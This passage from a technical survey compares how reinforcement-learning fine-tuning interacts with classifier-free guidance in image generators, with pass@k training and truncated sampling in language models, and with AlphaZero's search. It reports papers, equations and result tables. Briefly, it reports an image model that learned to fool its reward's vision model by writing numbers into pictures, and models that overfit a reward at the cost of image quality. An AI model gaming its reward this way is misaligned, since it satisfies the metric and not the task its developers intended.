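Guidance can help a lot. Liu, Li and colleagues (*GuidanceNFT*, 2026) tested Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium (SD3.5-M), an open image generator, before any reward training. On GenEval, which checks for the requested objects, counts, colours and positions, its success rate was 28.3% without guidance and 63.6% with guidance at $w=4$. The same change raised its score from 0.113 to 0.532 on an optical character recognition (OCR) test, which checks whether requested words appear legibly in the image.

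According to *Rethinking Classifier-Free Guidance for TI2I Flow Matching* (2026), CFG is intended to sample from a distribution proportional to $p(x)^{1-w}\,p(x\mid c)^w$, which favours images that are more likely with the prompt $c$ than without it. The sampler doesn't produce this distribution. In an example that Liu and colleagues solve exactly, each "image" is a single number, with variance 1 given the prompt and variance 4 without it. At $w=2$ the intended distribution would have variance 4/7, or about 0.57, but following $v_w$ gives 0.25. *Classifier-Free Guidance in Flow Matching* (2026) likewise derives that strong, fixed guidance can push samples too far and squeeze them together. So when developers train with guidance on, the images that earn the reward come from a distribution that the model would not produce without guidance.

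### Leaving guidance out of the update

Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, generated images from Stable Diffusion v1.4 with a guidance weight of 5, scored them, and trained the model on the results. At first they trained only the model's prediction with the prompt, because a reward that depends on the prompt gives no sensible target for its prediction with an empty prompt. Performance deteriorated rapidly after the first round of training.

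They hypothesized that each update changed the gap between $v_c$ and $v_\varnothing$, so the old guidance weight no longer suited it. The next batch of images would then be worse, and training on them would do further damage. To prevent this, they held the guidance weight constant and used the guided prediction in the training loss as well as in the sampler. This made no difference after one round but was essential in later ones.

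The published comparison covers a simple method that repeatedly fine-tunes on the best-scoring tenth of 10,000 images. It doesn't cover DDPO, the policy-gradient method the paper introduced. Black and colleagues didn't measure the calibration of the guidance, so their explanation is a hypothesis. They also reported no scores for the trained models with guidance off.

### Guidance as a way to explore

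Guidance also affects which images the model can learn from. Strong guidance improves image quality but reduces variety, so the model may never generate an image that earns a high reward. In *DiffExp*, Chae, Choi and colleagues (2025) trained Stable Diffusion v1.5 with DDPO on the prompt "a dolphin riding a bike". The model never generated images with a bicycle and changed the style of its images instead.

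Their remedy is to use extremely weak guidance while each image is still mostly noise, then switch to an ordinary weight of 5 or 7.5. They also emphasise a randomly chosen word of the prompt, such as "bike". With both changes, DDPO and another training method needed about 20% fewer samples to reach the same reward. Each change generally helped on its own. The weak guidance worked best when limited to the first tenth of the noise schedule.

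Chae and colleagues switched the exploration off when they measured the reward, and the advantage remained, including on animals and activities not in the training prompts. This tests the effect of removing the guidance schedule, but it doesn't show what the models could do without any guidance, because the test images were apparently still generated with the ordinary constant guidance weight.

### Training without guidance

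Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DiffusionNFT*, avoid the problem by leaving guidance out of both sampling and training. Their method, NFT (negative-aware fine-tuning), generates a group of images for each prompt and converts each image's reward into a weight $r$ between 0 and 1, with 0.5 for an average image. It then adds fresh noise to the finished images and trains on two predictions at once:

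$$v_\theta^{\pm}=v^{\text{old}}\pm\beta\,(v_\theta-v^{\text{old}})$$

$$\mathcal L=\mathbb E\big[r\,\|v_\theta^+-v\|^2+(1-r)\,\|v_\theta^--v\|^2\big]$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the model in training, $v^{\text{old}}$ is a frozen earlier copy, and $\beta$ sets the step size. Training moves $v_\theta$ towards good images. The sign in front of $v_\theta$ is reversed for bad images, so training moves it away from them.

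Zheng and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on five rewards. With guidance off throughout, its GenEval score rose from 0.24 to 0.94 and its OCR score from 0.12 to 0.91. The untrained model with guidance had scored 0.63 and 0.59. The trained model also beat the guided original by 1.49 to 0.85 on ImageReward, a model of human preferences that was not among the five rewards. They suggest that reinforcement learning can teach a model what guidance does, or replace guidance.

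They also compared NFT with Flow-GRPO, which applies GRPO to flow models and trains with guidance on. NFT reached 0.98 on GenEval within about 1,000 iterations, while Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 after more than 5,000. Across four tasks, NFT was 3 to 25 times faster. But the two methods also differ in their loss and their samplers, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the speedup came from dropping guidance.

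A user might well turn guidance back on after such training. Liu and colleagues tried this with three SD3.5-M models that they had trained by NFT without guidance. With $w=4$, the reward that each model had trained on fell:

- from 0.900 to 0.657 for GenEval;
- from 0.971 to 0.192 for OCR;
- from 1.519 to 1.495 for a sum of three learned scorers.

The four scores show how large the change was for the first two models. The GenEval figures here are success rates, but the training reward also gives partial credit.

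| | Untrained, guidance off | Untrained, $w=4$ | Trained, guidance off | Trained, $w=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval model, GenEval success | 0.283 | 0.636 | 0.855 | 0.565 |
| OCR model, OCR score | 0.113 | 0.532 | 0.971 | 0.235 |

On GenEval, training raised the model's score by 57 points without guidance and lowered it by 7 points with guidance, so its fit to the scaffold is −64 points. Guidance more than doubled the model's success before training but reduced it afterward.

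The guidance formula suggests a reason. At $w=4$, the change in the guided prediction is four times the change in $v_c$ minus three times the change in $v_\varnothing$. The NFT loss here trains only $v_c$, but the two predictions share weights, so $v_\varnothing$ also drifts, and the loss does nothing to keep it useful. When Liu and colleagues restored the original $v_\varnothing$, the GenEval model regained about 0.14 of the 0.23 it had lost to guidance, and the model trained on three scorers regained all of the much smaller amount it had lost. These results at least partly support Black and colleagues' miscalibration hypothesis. Restoring $v_\varnothing$ helped much less on SiT-XL/2, a generator for the 1,000 image categories of ImageNet.

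### How guided samples can reverse the update

Training on guided images makes the reward reflect what users will see, but standard NFT collapsed when Liu and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on images sampled with $w=4$. Over 100 updates, the average GenEval reward during training fell from 0.33 in the first ten to 0.10 in the last ten.

They traced the problem to the role of $v^{\text{old}}$ in the loss. Consider one noisy image $x_t$, and let $\alpha$ be the average weight $r$ of the finished images that could have led to it. Let $v^+$ be the average velocity towards those images when each counts in proportion to $r$, and $v^-$ the average when each counts in proportion to $1-r$. The difference $\Delta=v^+-v^-$ is the direction that leads to more reward. Write $d=v_\theta-v^{\text{old}}$ for the update and $C$ for the point around which the loss places its two predictions, which Liu and colleagues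 call the centre. Standard NFT uses $C=v^{\text{old}}$. Apart from a constant, the loss at this noisy image is

$$\alpha\,\|C+\beta d-v^+\|^2+(1-\alpha)\,\|C-\beta d-v^-\|^2$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $d$ to zero gives the best update:

$$\beta d^*=\alpha\,(v^+-C)+(1-\alpha)\,(C-v^-)$$

The correct centre is the plain average velocity of the noised samples, $\bar v=\alpha v^++(1-\alpha)v^-$. If the centre is off by an error $e$, so that $C=\bar v+e$, then $v^+-C=(1-\alpha)\Delta-e$ and $C-v^-=\alpha\Delta+e$. Substituting these gives

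$$d^*=\underbrace{\frac{2\alpha(1-\alpha)}{\beta}\,\Delta}_{\text{reward}}+\underbrace{\frac{1-2\alpha}{\beta}\,e}_{\text{centre error}}$$

For example, if $\alpha=0.2$, $\beta=1$ and $e=-0.6\Delta$, the reward term is $0.32\Delta$ and the error term is $0.6\times(-0.6\Delta)=-0.36\Delta$. The update is $-0.04\Delta$, a small step in the wrong direction. With $\alpha=0.8$ and the same error, the error term changes sign and the update becomes $0.68\Delta$, more than twice the intended $0.32\Delta$. At $\alpha=0.5$ the error has no effect.

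A value as low as 0.2 would be rare in these experiments. With the weights that Liu and colleagues used on SD3.5-M, an image gets $r=0.2$ only if its reward is three standard deviations below the average for its prompt. At a more typical $\alpha=0.4$, the error would have to reach $-2.4\Delta$ to cancel the reward term. An error that large relative to $\Delta$ is still plausible, because when all the weights are close to 0.5, $v^+$ and $v^-$ differ little and $\Delta$ is small.

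With unguided samples, $v^{\text{old}}$ is about right as a centre, because the model that made the images also predicts their average velocity. Guided images come from a different distribution. In the one-number example, a quarter of the way from noise to image, the correct centre is $-1.19x_t$. The model's prediction with the prompt is $-0.80x_t$, and the guided prediction is $-1.91x_t$, so using the guided prediction as the centre gives an even larger error. It also did worse on SD3.5-M, where the average training reward fell from 0.31 to 0.02.

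### The correction and its limits

GuidanceNFT estimates the correct centre with an extra network. This network learns the average velocity of the guided images by ordinary flow training, without rewards, and keeps learning as those images change. The method shifts both of NFT's predictions to centre them on this estimate, then updates the model as before. Users don't need the extra network to generate images.

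In the setting where standard NFT had collapsed, the average training reward now rose from 0.32 to 0.50. Liu and colleagues also mixed the two centres in different proportions. After 100 updates, the GenEval score, tested with guidance, was 0.60 with NFT's centre, 0.73 and 0.76 with the mixtures, and 0.82 with the fully corrected centre.

In an experiment on SiT-XL/2, standard NFT and GuidanceNFT both trained in every round on images that the original, frozen model had generated with $w=1.5$. This prevented the feedback loop that Black and colleagues proposed, in which bad updates spoil the next round's images. Standard NFT still improved at first and then fell below the untrained model by update 200, both with and without guidance, while GuidanceNFT kept improving.

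Training can also be unstable without guidance. In another run on SiT-XL/2, standard NFT trained entirely on unguided images. The reward was PickScore, a learned measure of human preference, which rose from 18.85 to 20.16 by update 200 and then fell to 18.32 by update 400. Zheng and colleagues also saw unguided training collapse when they removed the part of the loss that handles bad images.

Results under guidance also depend on the training algorithm. *Flow-DPPO* (2026) compares five algorithms on the image model FLUX2-9B with $w=4$. Final scores on GenEval2, the benchmark that supplied the reward, ranged from 54.6% for Flow-GRPO to 91.0% for the best variant of Flow-DPPO. Other methods can therefore train on guided samples without GuidanceNFT's correction.

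Two other results from Liu and colleagues complicate their account. First, standard NFT scored 0.60 after 100 updates in the same setting where its training reward had fallen to about 0.1. The test used 40 sampling steps and training used five, so if these were the same run, much of the collapse may have been specific to very short sampling. Second, adding a little random noise to the corrected centre hardly changed the direction of the updates, but the score fell from 0.82 to 0.71 with the smaller amount of noise and to 0.77 with the larger. Variation between training runs may therefore be considerable, and most of these comparisons seem to rest on one run each.

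The correction also makes each update on SD3.5-M take about 1.7 times as long. With a version that uses less compute and the same total training time, GuidanceNFT scored 0.950 on the GenEval reward, compared with 0.898 for unguided NFT. On OCR, GuidanceNFT scored 0.969 and unguided NFT scored 0.972.

### High reward, worse pictures

The OCR model overfit its reward most strikingly. Standard NFT, trained and tested without guidance, scored 0.971 on legible text, but its GenEval success fell from 28.3% before training to 3.5%. It drew the requested words but mostly left out the rest of the scene. Because no guidance was used, this failure comes from the reward rather than from dependence on a scaffold.

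GuidanceNFT raised the OCR reward slightly, to 0.975, and GenEval success to 48.8%. Part of the GenEval gain comes from using guidance during the test, since adding guidance to the standard NFT model already raised its success to 26.5%. The untrained model with guidance still scored higher, at 63.6%. Training on guided images reduced the damage to the rest of the picture but didn't prevent it.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, report a similar pattern for another method. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) introduced a way to train image models with their original loss, in which images with higher rewards count for more. Zhu and colleagues list its results on SD3.5-M with and without guidance:

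| Reward | Guidance | Score on that reward | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenEval | Off | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| GenEval | On | 0.86 | 1.06 |
| OCR | Off | 0.97 | −0.64 |
| OCR | On | 0.96 | 0.96 |

Guidance slightly lowered the trained reward and greatly improved a measure not used in training. It is unclear from these figures whether the weights are better or the guidance only improves the images at test time.

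Training with guidance on doesn't rule out overfitting either. Flow-GRPO reached 0.95 on GenEval both with and without a penalty for departing from the original model, but its ImageReward was 1.03 with the penalty and 0.44 without it. When Black and colleagues rewarded a guided model for drawing the right number of animals, it instead learned to fool the vision model that supplied the reward by writing the number in the picture. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles.

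Zhu and colleagues' own method trains without guidance but penalises the model for departing from the original model run with guidance, which moves some of the effect of guidance into the weights. When guidance was turned on at $w=3$, their GenEval model's score fell from 0.93 to 0.92 and their OCR model's from 0.92 to 0.87. Both drops are far smaller than those of the NFT models, so unguided training doesn't have to make a model incompatible with guidance.

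### Guided training, tested with guidance off

If a model had come to depend on guidance, turning it off would cost the trained model more than it cost the untrained one. The appendices of *GuidanceNFT* contain the scores needed to check this. Liu and colleagues trained SiT-XL/2 on images sampled with $w=1.5$ and measured its PickScore after 400 updates:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
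|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance off | 18.85 | 21.47 | +2.62 |
| $w=1.5$ | 19.29 | 21.58 | +2.29 |
| Guidance's contribution | 0.44 | 0.11 | −0.32 |

The bare model gained more than the guided one, so the fit is negative and there is no sign of dependence. Guidance added 0.48 points at update 100, 0.35 at update 200 and 0.11 at the end. The scores might also be approaching the maximum PickScore, which would shrink the difference anyway.

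PickScore was the training reward, so this table can't rule out overfitting to it. With guidance off, other measures at update 200 are somewhat reassuring. The Inception Score, which rewards recognisable and varied images, rose from 115 to 200, and the Fréchet inception distance, which compares generated images with real ones (lower is better), barely changed, from 11.3 to 11.1. With guidance on, however, this distance worsened from 4.5 to 13.9. Liu and colleagues argue that reward training is meant to move images away from the average real photograph, and that it is fairer to compare them with real images that PickScore rates highly. On that comparison, the guided model's distance still rose, from 4.3 to 6.8.

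The results for SD3.5-M are similar. After 100 updates of GuidanceNFT on images sampled with $w=4$, its GenEval score was 0.75 with guidance off and 0.82 with it on. Before training, it scored 0.28 and 0.64, although those are success rates and the later figures may include partial credit. The gap between guidance off and on still shrank from 35 points to about 6.

ELF-B, a language model that generates text by a flow process, also uses guidance, in an internal form whose strength users can change. Liu and colleagues trained it at strength 3, rewarding text to which the older language model GPT-2 assigns high probability. Perplexity, which falls as that probability rises, dropped from 24.0 to 16.2 at strength 3 and from 29.6 to 18.3 at strength 1, which adds no guidance. The variety of the words changed little, so the model had not simply begun to repeat itself.

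GuidanceNFT's training method probably explains much of this. Guidance affects which images the model learns from, but the update changes $v_c$, the prediction the sampler uses when guidance is off. Unlike a harness that repairs malformed tool calls, guidance therefore doesn't hide the bare model's errors from the update.

The fix used by Black and colleagues instead trains the guided combination $v_w$. With a weight of 5, that combination is $5v_c-4v_\varnothing$, so training can raise the reward by changing $v_\varnothing$, which has no effect on the images once guidance is off. A model trained this way seems more likely to depend on guidance, but they didn't test for it. Zheng and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues also report no guidance-off scores for Flow-GRPO in their comparisons.

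Liu and colleagues also report the OCR model's scores of 0.975 and 48.8% only with guidance on ($w=4$), so we don't know what either score would be with guidance off.

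## Experiments on repeated and truncated sampling

Repeated sampling is as easy to switch off as guidance, because the user can draw one answer instead of several. For a model trained to succeed within several attempts, the single-attempt success rate is therefore a removal test, and researchers who train language models this way often report it.

### Where pass@k training puts its weight

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. Suppose a model solves a prompt with probability $p$ on each independent attempt. All $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

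$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,\qquad \nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k = k(1-p)^{k-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,p$$

On this prompt, training for pass@k follows the same direction as ordinary training, $\nabla_\theta\,p$, but scales the step by $k(1-p)^{k-1}$. With $k=8$, this weight is about 3.8 at $p=0.1$ and 0.013 at $p=0.6$, so a prompt that the model solves 10% of the time gets almost 300 times the weight of one that it solves 60% of the time.

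On a single prompt, anything that raises pass@8 also raises pass@1. The averages over several prompts can still move in opposite directions, as in this invented case with two prompts:

| | Hard prompt | Easy prompt | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| pass@1 before | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| pass@1 after | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
| pass@8 before | 0.570 | 1.000 | 0.785 |
| pass@8 after | 0.832 | 1.000 | 0.916 |

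The model got worse at the easy prompt, but eight attempts still almost always include a correct one. A developer who looked only at pass@8 would see a 13-point gain, even though a user who takes the first answer would get a correct one less often.

### When single-attempt accuracy falls

Both prompts share the same weights, so an update that helps with one can hurt the other. Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training*, worked out when this lowers pass@1. Write $J_k$ for mean pass@k over all prompts, and $w_k(x)$ for the weight above. Define the agreement of a prompt $x$ as

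$$a(x)=\nabla_\theta\,p(x)\cdot\nabla_\theta J_1$$

It is positive if learning to solve $x$ also tends to raise average single-attempt accuracy, and negative if it tends to lower it. Then

$$\nabla_\theta J_k\cdot\nabla_\theta J_1=\mathbb E_x\big[w_k(x)\,a(x)\big]$$

If the right-hand side is negative, a small enough step towards higher pass@k lowers pass@1. The unweighted average of $a(x)$ can't be negative, because it equals the squared length of $\nabla_\theta J_1$. So this conflict arises only when the weighting favours prompts with negative agreement strongly enough to outweigh the rest. Hard prompts don't always have negative agreement, so pass@k training can affect pass@1 differently on two datasets with the same average accuracy.

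The researchers first looked for the conflict in two reasoning models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on competition maths problems. They kept only problems that a model nearly always or almost never solved, which left 464 easy problems and 86 hard ones for the 8-billion-parameter model. The hard problems tended to have negative agreement, and applying the pass@k weights turned the average agreement from positive to negative. This shows that the conflict can occur in real models, but the researchers left out problems of middling difficulty and computed gradients for only the final layer.

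A training experiment avoided both restrictions. Barakat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small maths model, for pass@8 over 500 steps and tested it on 500 held-out problems. They repeated this five times. In the four-score table, a single attempt is the bare model:

| | Before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 70.1% | 67.7% | −2.4 |
| Eight attempts | 83.8% | 85.5% | +1.7 |
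| Contribution of the extra attempts | 13.7 | 17.8 | +4.1 |

The fit to the scaffold is about 4 points, more than the whole gain with eight attempts. The two gradients were slightly aligned at the start (a cosine of +0.03) but increasingly opposed later (−0.25 at the end), so a measurement taken before training would have missed the problem. The effect is small but consistent across runs, though it comes from one model and one kind of task. The table compares the model only with its own starting point, so it doesn't show how much ordinary training would have raised pass@1.

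### Training for eight attempts at a programming problem

An earlier and larger experiment allows a comparison with ordinary training. Tang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Language Models for Inference Time Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, trained Llama 3.1 70B Instruct on competitive programming problems to improve either the average attempt or pass@8.

Their pass@8 method credits each attempt with what it adds to the group. Attempt $i$ gets the advantage

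$$A_i=\max(r_1,\dots,r_k)-\max_{j\neq i}r_j$$

With pass/fail rewards, this is zero unless exactly one attempt passes. If two of eight programs pass, neither was necessary, so the model learns nothing from that problem. The chance that exactly one passes is $kp(1-p)^{k-1}$, which is the weight from the derivation times the success rate.

The experiments used a plain policy gradient and PPO, a common variant that limits how much each update can change the model. TACO is a second set of programming problems, which was not used for training.

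| Algorithm | Trained for | CodeContests pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | TACO (easy) pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy gradient | One attempt | 26.2 | 35.1 | 39.8 | 29.9 | 34.5 | 38.2 |
| Policy gradient | Eight attempts | 20.6 | 41.7 | 51.8 | 29.6 | 43.2 | 48.9 |
| PPO | One attempt | 24.9 | 34.6 | 41.1 | 27.5 | 35.3 | 39.5 |
| PPO | Eight attempts | 21.2 | 41.4 | 51.0 | 28.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

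Training for several attempts often lowers single-attempt accuracy (pass@1), but not always. On the CodeContests test problems, training for eight attempts lowered it by 4 to 6 points. On TACO it hardly lowered it at all, and the gains with more attempts were about as large. On the CodeContests validation problems, one PPO variant trained for several attempts scored 21.6% at a single attempt, compared with 20.0% for ordinary PPO.

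The advantage also carried over to budgets the model had not trained for, and was larger at 100 attempts than at 10. Some of it may arise because ordinary training made the model worse. Tang and colleagues saw pass@8 fall as they trained for single attempts, while the model trained with PPO for several attempts stayed closer to the original. The results table has no row for the untrained model, so we can't tell how much of the 12-point difference at 100 attempts comes from one method improving the model and how much from the other making it worse.

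### Five adapters with one attempt each

A model trained for pass@k draws every attempt from the same distribution and may repeat itself. If a problem has five possible approaches and the model chooses among them uniformly at random, five attempts cover all five only 3.8% of the time. In *Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives*, Mahajan, Zhang and Pacchiano (2026) instead trained five policies together and drew one answer from each. In the language-model experiments, the policies shared a frozen model and differed only in small sets of added weights called adapters.

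They compared this with a single policy trained for five attempts. The pass@1 of the five policies is their average.

| Task | Single policy, pass@1 | pass@5 | Five policies, pass@1 | pass@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 93.4 | 95.5 | 32.5 | 99.7 |
| Knights and knaves | 56.8 | 90.6 | 39.8 | 93.2 |
| Sudoku (4×4) | 40.9 | 74.2 | 34.6 | 80.3 |
| GSM-Symbolic | 52.1 | 85.5 | 56.6 | 90.4 |

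Mahajan and colleagues used tiny networks trained from scratch for the arithmetic task, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model for the two puzzles, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for GSM-Symbolic, a set of word problems. Pass@5 rose on all four tasks, while pass@1 fell on all but GSM-Symbolic. On GSM-Symbolic, the single policy collapsed late in two of three training runs, and they used a checkpoint from before the collapse.

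They then kept the trained adapters and changed only the sampling rule. The gain depends almost entirely on sampling every adapter once. Choosing an adapter at random for each of the five answers gave worse results than the single policy on three of the four tasks. When all five Sudoku answers came from the best adapter, pass@5 was between 46% and 48%, against 73% to 75% for the single policy. One attempt from a typical adapter already succeeded about 35% of the time, so further attempts from the same adapter added little.

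Extra weights don't explain the gain on Sudoku, because a single adapter five times as large still scored 74.2%. But in the knights-and-knaves puzzles, part of the 93.2% may come from dividing up the guesses. Each puzzle asks which of two people tell the truth, so there are only four possible answers, and four policies that each always gave a different one would solve every puzzle between them without any reasoning. Individually, the trained adapters had success rates of 33% to 45%, above the 25% expected from always giving the same answer, but every one of them was worse than the single policy.

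### Diversity and imperfect scorers

If a system will always draw $N$ answers and can recognise a correct one, lower single-attempt accuracy is not a defect. Suppose 60% of problems need method A, the rest need method B, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds. Always using A gives 60% accuracy however many attempts the system makes. Choosing A or B at random on each attempt gives 50% accuracy with one attempt and 99.6% with eight. Chow and colleagues made this argument in 2024 when they proposed training for best-of-N.

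The argument requires a scorer that can find the correct answer. Tests can often do this for code, at least roughly, but many tasks have only a learned scorer that makes mistakes. Barakat and colleagues add that several attempts are impractical in some deployments, which need a reliable first answer.

A simple model shows how mistakes change the calculation. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct answer and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, and the system returns one accepted answer at random. If it accepts anything, the answer it returns is correct with probability

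$$\frac{p}{p+f(1-p)}$$

With $p=0.1$ and $f=0.1$ this is 53%, and no number of extra attempts can raise accuracy above it. With a perfect scorer, the limit would be 100%. Applied to the two invented prompts above, with eight attempts each, the model gives:

| Wrong answers accepted | Mean accuracy before | Mean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.785 | 0.916 |
| 10% | 0.709 | 0.811 |
| 50% | 0.564 | 0.578 |
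| 70% | 0.532 | 0.516 |
| All | 0.500 | 0.450 |

The same change in the model is a clear improvement with a good scorer and a loss with a poor one. In this simple model, more attempts never lower accuracy. With a real scorer, picking the highest-rated answer can lower accuracy as attempts increase, since each one is another chance for a wrong answer to get a very high rating. Chow and colleagues observed this with Gemma 2B on competition maths. With their learned scorer, accuracy generally fell as $N$ grew. It fell faster when they made the sampling more random, but still rose with $N$ when there was very little randomness.

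Training with the imperfect scorer in place had a different effect from pass@k training. The 4-point gain in best-of-32 accuracy mentioned earlier came with an equal gain in single-attempt accuracy, from 22% to 26%. The fit is therefore zero, and nothing suggests that the model came to depend on the 32 attempts. Its pass@32 did not improve significantly. The model apparently learned to be right more often, which also makes it easier for the scorer to select a correct answer.

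Using the true answers to select among attempts during training raised pass@32 from 60.0% to 67.0%. On HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, training for several attempts raised pass@16 from 61.6% to 67.1%, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8%. The paper's main text gives no single-attempt scores for these models. When the learned scorer chose among attempts, models trained on the true answers did substantially worse than the one trained with that scorer, so even among best-of-N systems, the best policy depends on which scorer makes the selection.

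### Retries that build on the first attempt

In best-of-N, the model generates each attempt independently, but in self-correction it reads its first answer before writing a second. Chow and colleagues list self-correction as another inference strategy that training could take into account, and cite Kumar and colleagues (2024), who used reinforcement learning to train language models to correct themselves.

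If only the second answer earns a reward, its accuracy alone doesn't show whether the model has learned to correct itself. Let $p_1$ be the accuracy of the first answer, $c$ the chance that the model corrects a wrong one, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The accuracy of the second answer is

$$p_2=p_1(1-b)+(1-p_1)\,c$$

A model that is right 60% of the time and never changes its answer earns the same reward as one that is right 40% of the time at first, then corrects a third of its mistakes and keeps all its right answers. Both end at 60%, but without the retry the second model would score only 40%. A useful report would give accuracy before and after the retry, along with how often the model corrects wrong answers and how often it changes right answers to wrong ones.

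### Tokens that the sampler never draws

Truncated sampling restricts which tokens can be chosen at each step. Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens (this $k$ is unrelated to the one in pass@k). Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. In both methods, the sampler then rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from them. This avoids the occasional very unlikely token that can ruin an answer.

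A token that the sampler cuts off never appears in a rollout, so it never contributes to a bad result and training never penalises it directly. Its probability still changes, because raising or lowering one token's probability affects all the others. Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, calculated the direction. Let $\pi$ be the model's full distribution over tokens and $\mu$ the truncated one. If every sampled token gets the same advantage $A$, the average change in the model's raw token scores is

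$$\Delta z=\eta A\,(\mu-\pi)$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Without truncation, $\mu=\pi$ and the average change is zero. Suppose instead that three tokens have probabilities 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05, and top-p sampling at 0.95 removes the third. The truncated probabilities are about 0.63, 0.37 and 0. If $A=-1$, the scores of the first two tokens fall by $0.03\eta$ and $0.02\eta$, while the score of the third rises by $0.05\eta$. Penalising the visible tokens makes the hidden one more likely. If $A$ is positive, the hidden token becomes less likely.

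These effects need not cancel, even though GRPO's advantages add up to zero over the attempts in each group, because a long attempt contributes more tokens than a short one. Suppose four correct answers of 500 tokens each have advantage +0.5 and four wrong ones of 1,500 tokens each have advantage −0.5. If every token counts equally, the average advantage per token is −0.25. Long answers do fail more often, especially when the trainer counts answers that hit the length limit as failures.

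Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on maths problems, sampling with top-k at 20 and top-p at 0.95 and counting over-length answers as failures. The model's token probabilities became steadily more spread out, and its accuracy on held-out problems fell from 45.8% to 28.1% at step 25 and zero at step 50. When they left over-length answers out of the update instead, the average advantage became positive and the probabilities grew more concentrated. With exact sampling, the two rules gave almost the same results over 15 steps.

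This collapse differs from ordinary dependence on a scaffold. At first the sampler hides the growing tail of unlikely tokens, but the tail eventually becomes large enough to ruin answers even with truncation on.

### Matching the truncation in training

The usual remedy for a difference between the sampling and training distributions is to multiply each token's update by the ratio of its probabilities under the two distributions. Here the correction left 98% of the effect in place, because reweighting sampled tokens cannot make up for tokens that were never sampled.

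The remedy that works is to apply the same truncation when computing the update. The trainer removes the tokens that the sampler removed, and rescales the rest. Wang and colleagues tested this on a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model that had already trained for 20 steps with uncorrected truncation and scored 78.7%. Entropy here measures how spread out the full token distribution is. After ten more steps, averaged over four runs, the results were:

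| Sampling during training | Truncation in the update | Held-out accuracy | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truncated | No | 75.3% | +0.215 |
| Truncated | Yes | 84.2% | +0.035 |
| Exact | Not needed | 84.0% | +0.007 |

Part of the corrected models' gain may be recovery from those first 20 steps, but the difference between the corrected and uncorrected models is large and appeared in all four runs. The researchers tested every model with truncation on, including the ones trained without it. This was in effect a transfer test for the exact-sampling models, which did as well as the model trained with the sampler.

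Developers had adopted this fix before Wang and colleagues explained it. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), a report on an open model from the company DeepSeek, describes saving the sampler's truncation masks and applying them during training. It says DeepSeek truncates to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. It also says that top-p sampling with the saved masks preserves language consistency, but gives no figures for this. *Stale but Stable* (2026) reports that Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1 uses the same technique, though the paper's own experiments turn truncation off. NLPO, an older method from *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), also restricts the model's choices during training, limiting them to the top-p tokens of a periodically updated copy of the policy.

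Not everyone corrects for truncation or other changes to the sampling distribution. Wang and colleagues surveyed training software, technical reports and public recipes, and found 55 entries that described how sampling was done during training. Seven of these used an altered sampler without correcting for it.

Saving the mask stops the drift, but the update then no longer acts directly on the tokens that the sampler cut off. In the formula, the model's own distribution during training becomes $\mu$, which gives those tokens a probability of zero, so training neither makes them more likely nor teaches the model to avoid them. In the experiments with the 2-billion-parameter model, the sampler kept about 99% of the probability on average, so a user who turned truncation off would get roughly ten such tokens in a 1,000-token answer. Many would probably be harmless, but the 9-billion-parameter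 results include no test with truncation off to show how much they reduce accuracy.

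## Removal tests on game-playing agents trained with search or action filters

A truncated sampler only removes some of a model's options, but the search in a game-playing program can replace the model's choice entirely. A safety filter can do the same to a robot's chosen action. Whether the model learns from the correction depends largely on whether training uses the corrected choice as an example to imitate or only passes on the reward that choice earned.

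### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, imitates the correction. It combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS). For a position $s$, the network gives each move $a$ a probability $p(a\mid s)$ and predicts the result as a value $v$, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, describe the training loop:

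1. From the current position, the search repeatedly follows the move with the highest $Q(s,a)+U(s,a)$ until it reaches a position it has not yet examined. $Q$ is the average value found so far after the move. With $N$ counting visits and $c$ a constant, the second term favours moves that have a high probability but few visits:

$$U(s,a)=c\,p(a\mid s)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

2. The network evaluates the new position, and its value updates $Q$ and $N$ for every move on the path there.
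3. After a set number of these simulations, the program picks its move with probability $\pi(a\mid s)$, which is essentially the move's share of the visits.
4. When the game ends, the program stores each position with its $\pi$ and the final result $z$. Training then reduces the following loss, plus a small penalty on large weights:

$$(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\log p(a\mid s)$$

Suppose that $c=2$ and the search has visited three moves 12, 3 and 1 times. The network gave them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their average values are 0.1, 0.3 and −0.2. Their totals are about 0.53, 0.70 and 0.20, so the search tries the second move next, even though the network gave the first a much higher probability. If the second move ends up with 70% of the visits, training pushes its probability from 0.2 towards 0.7.

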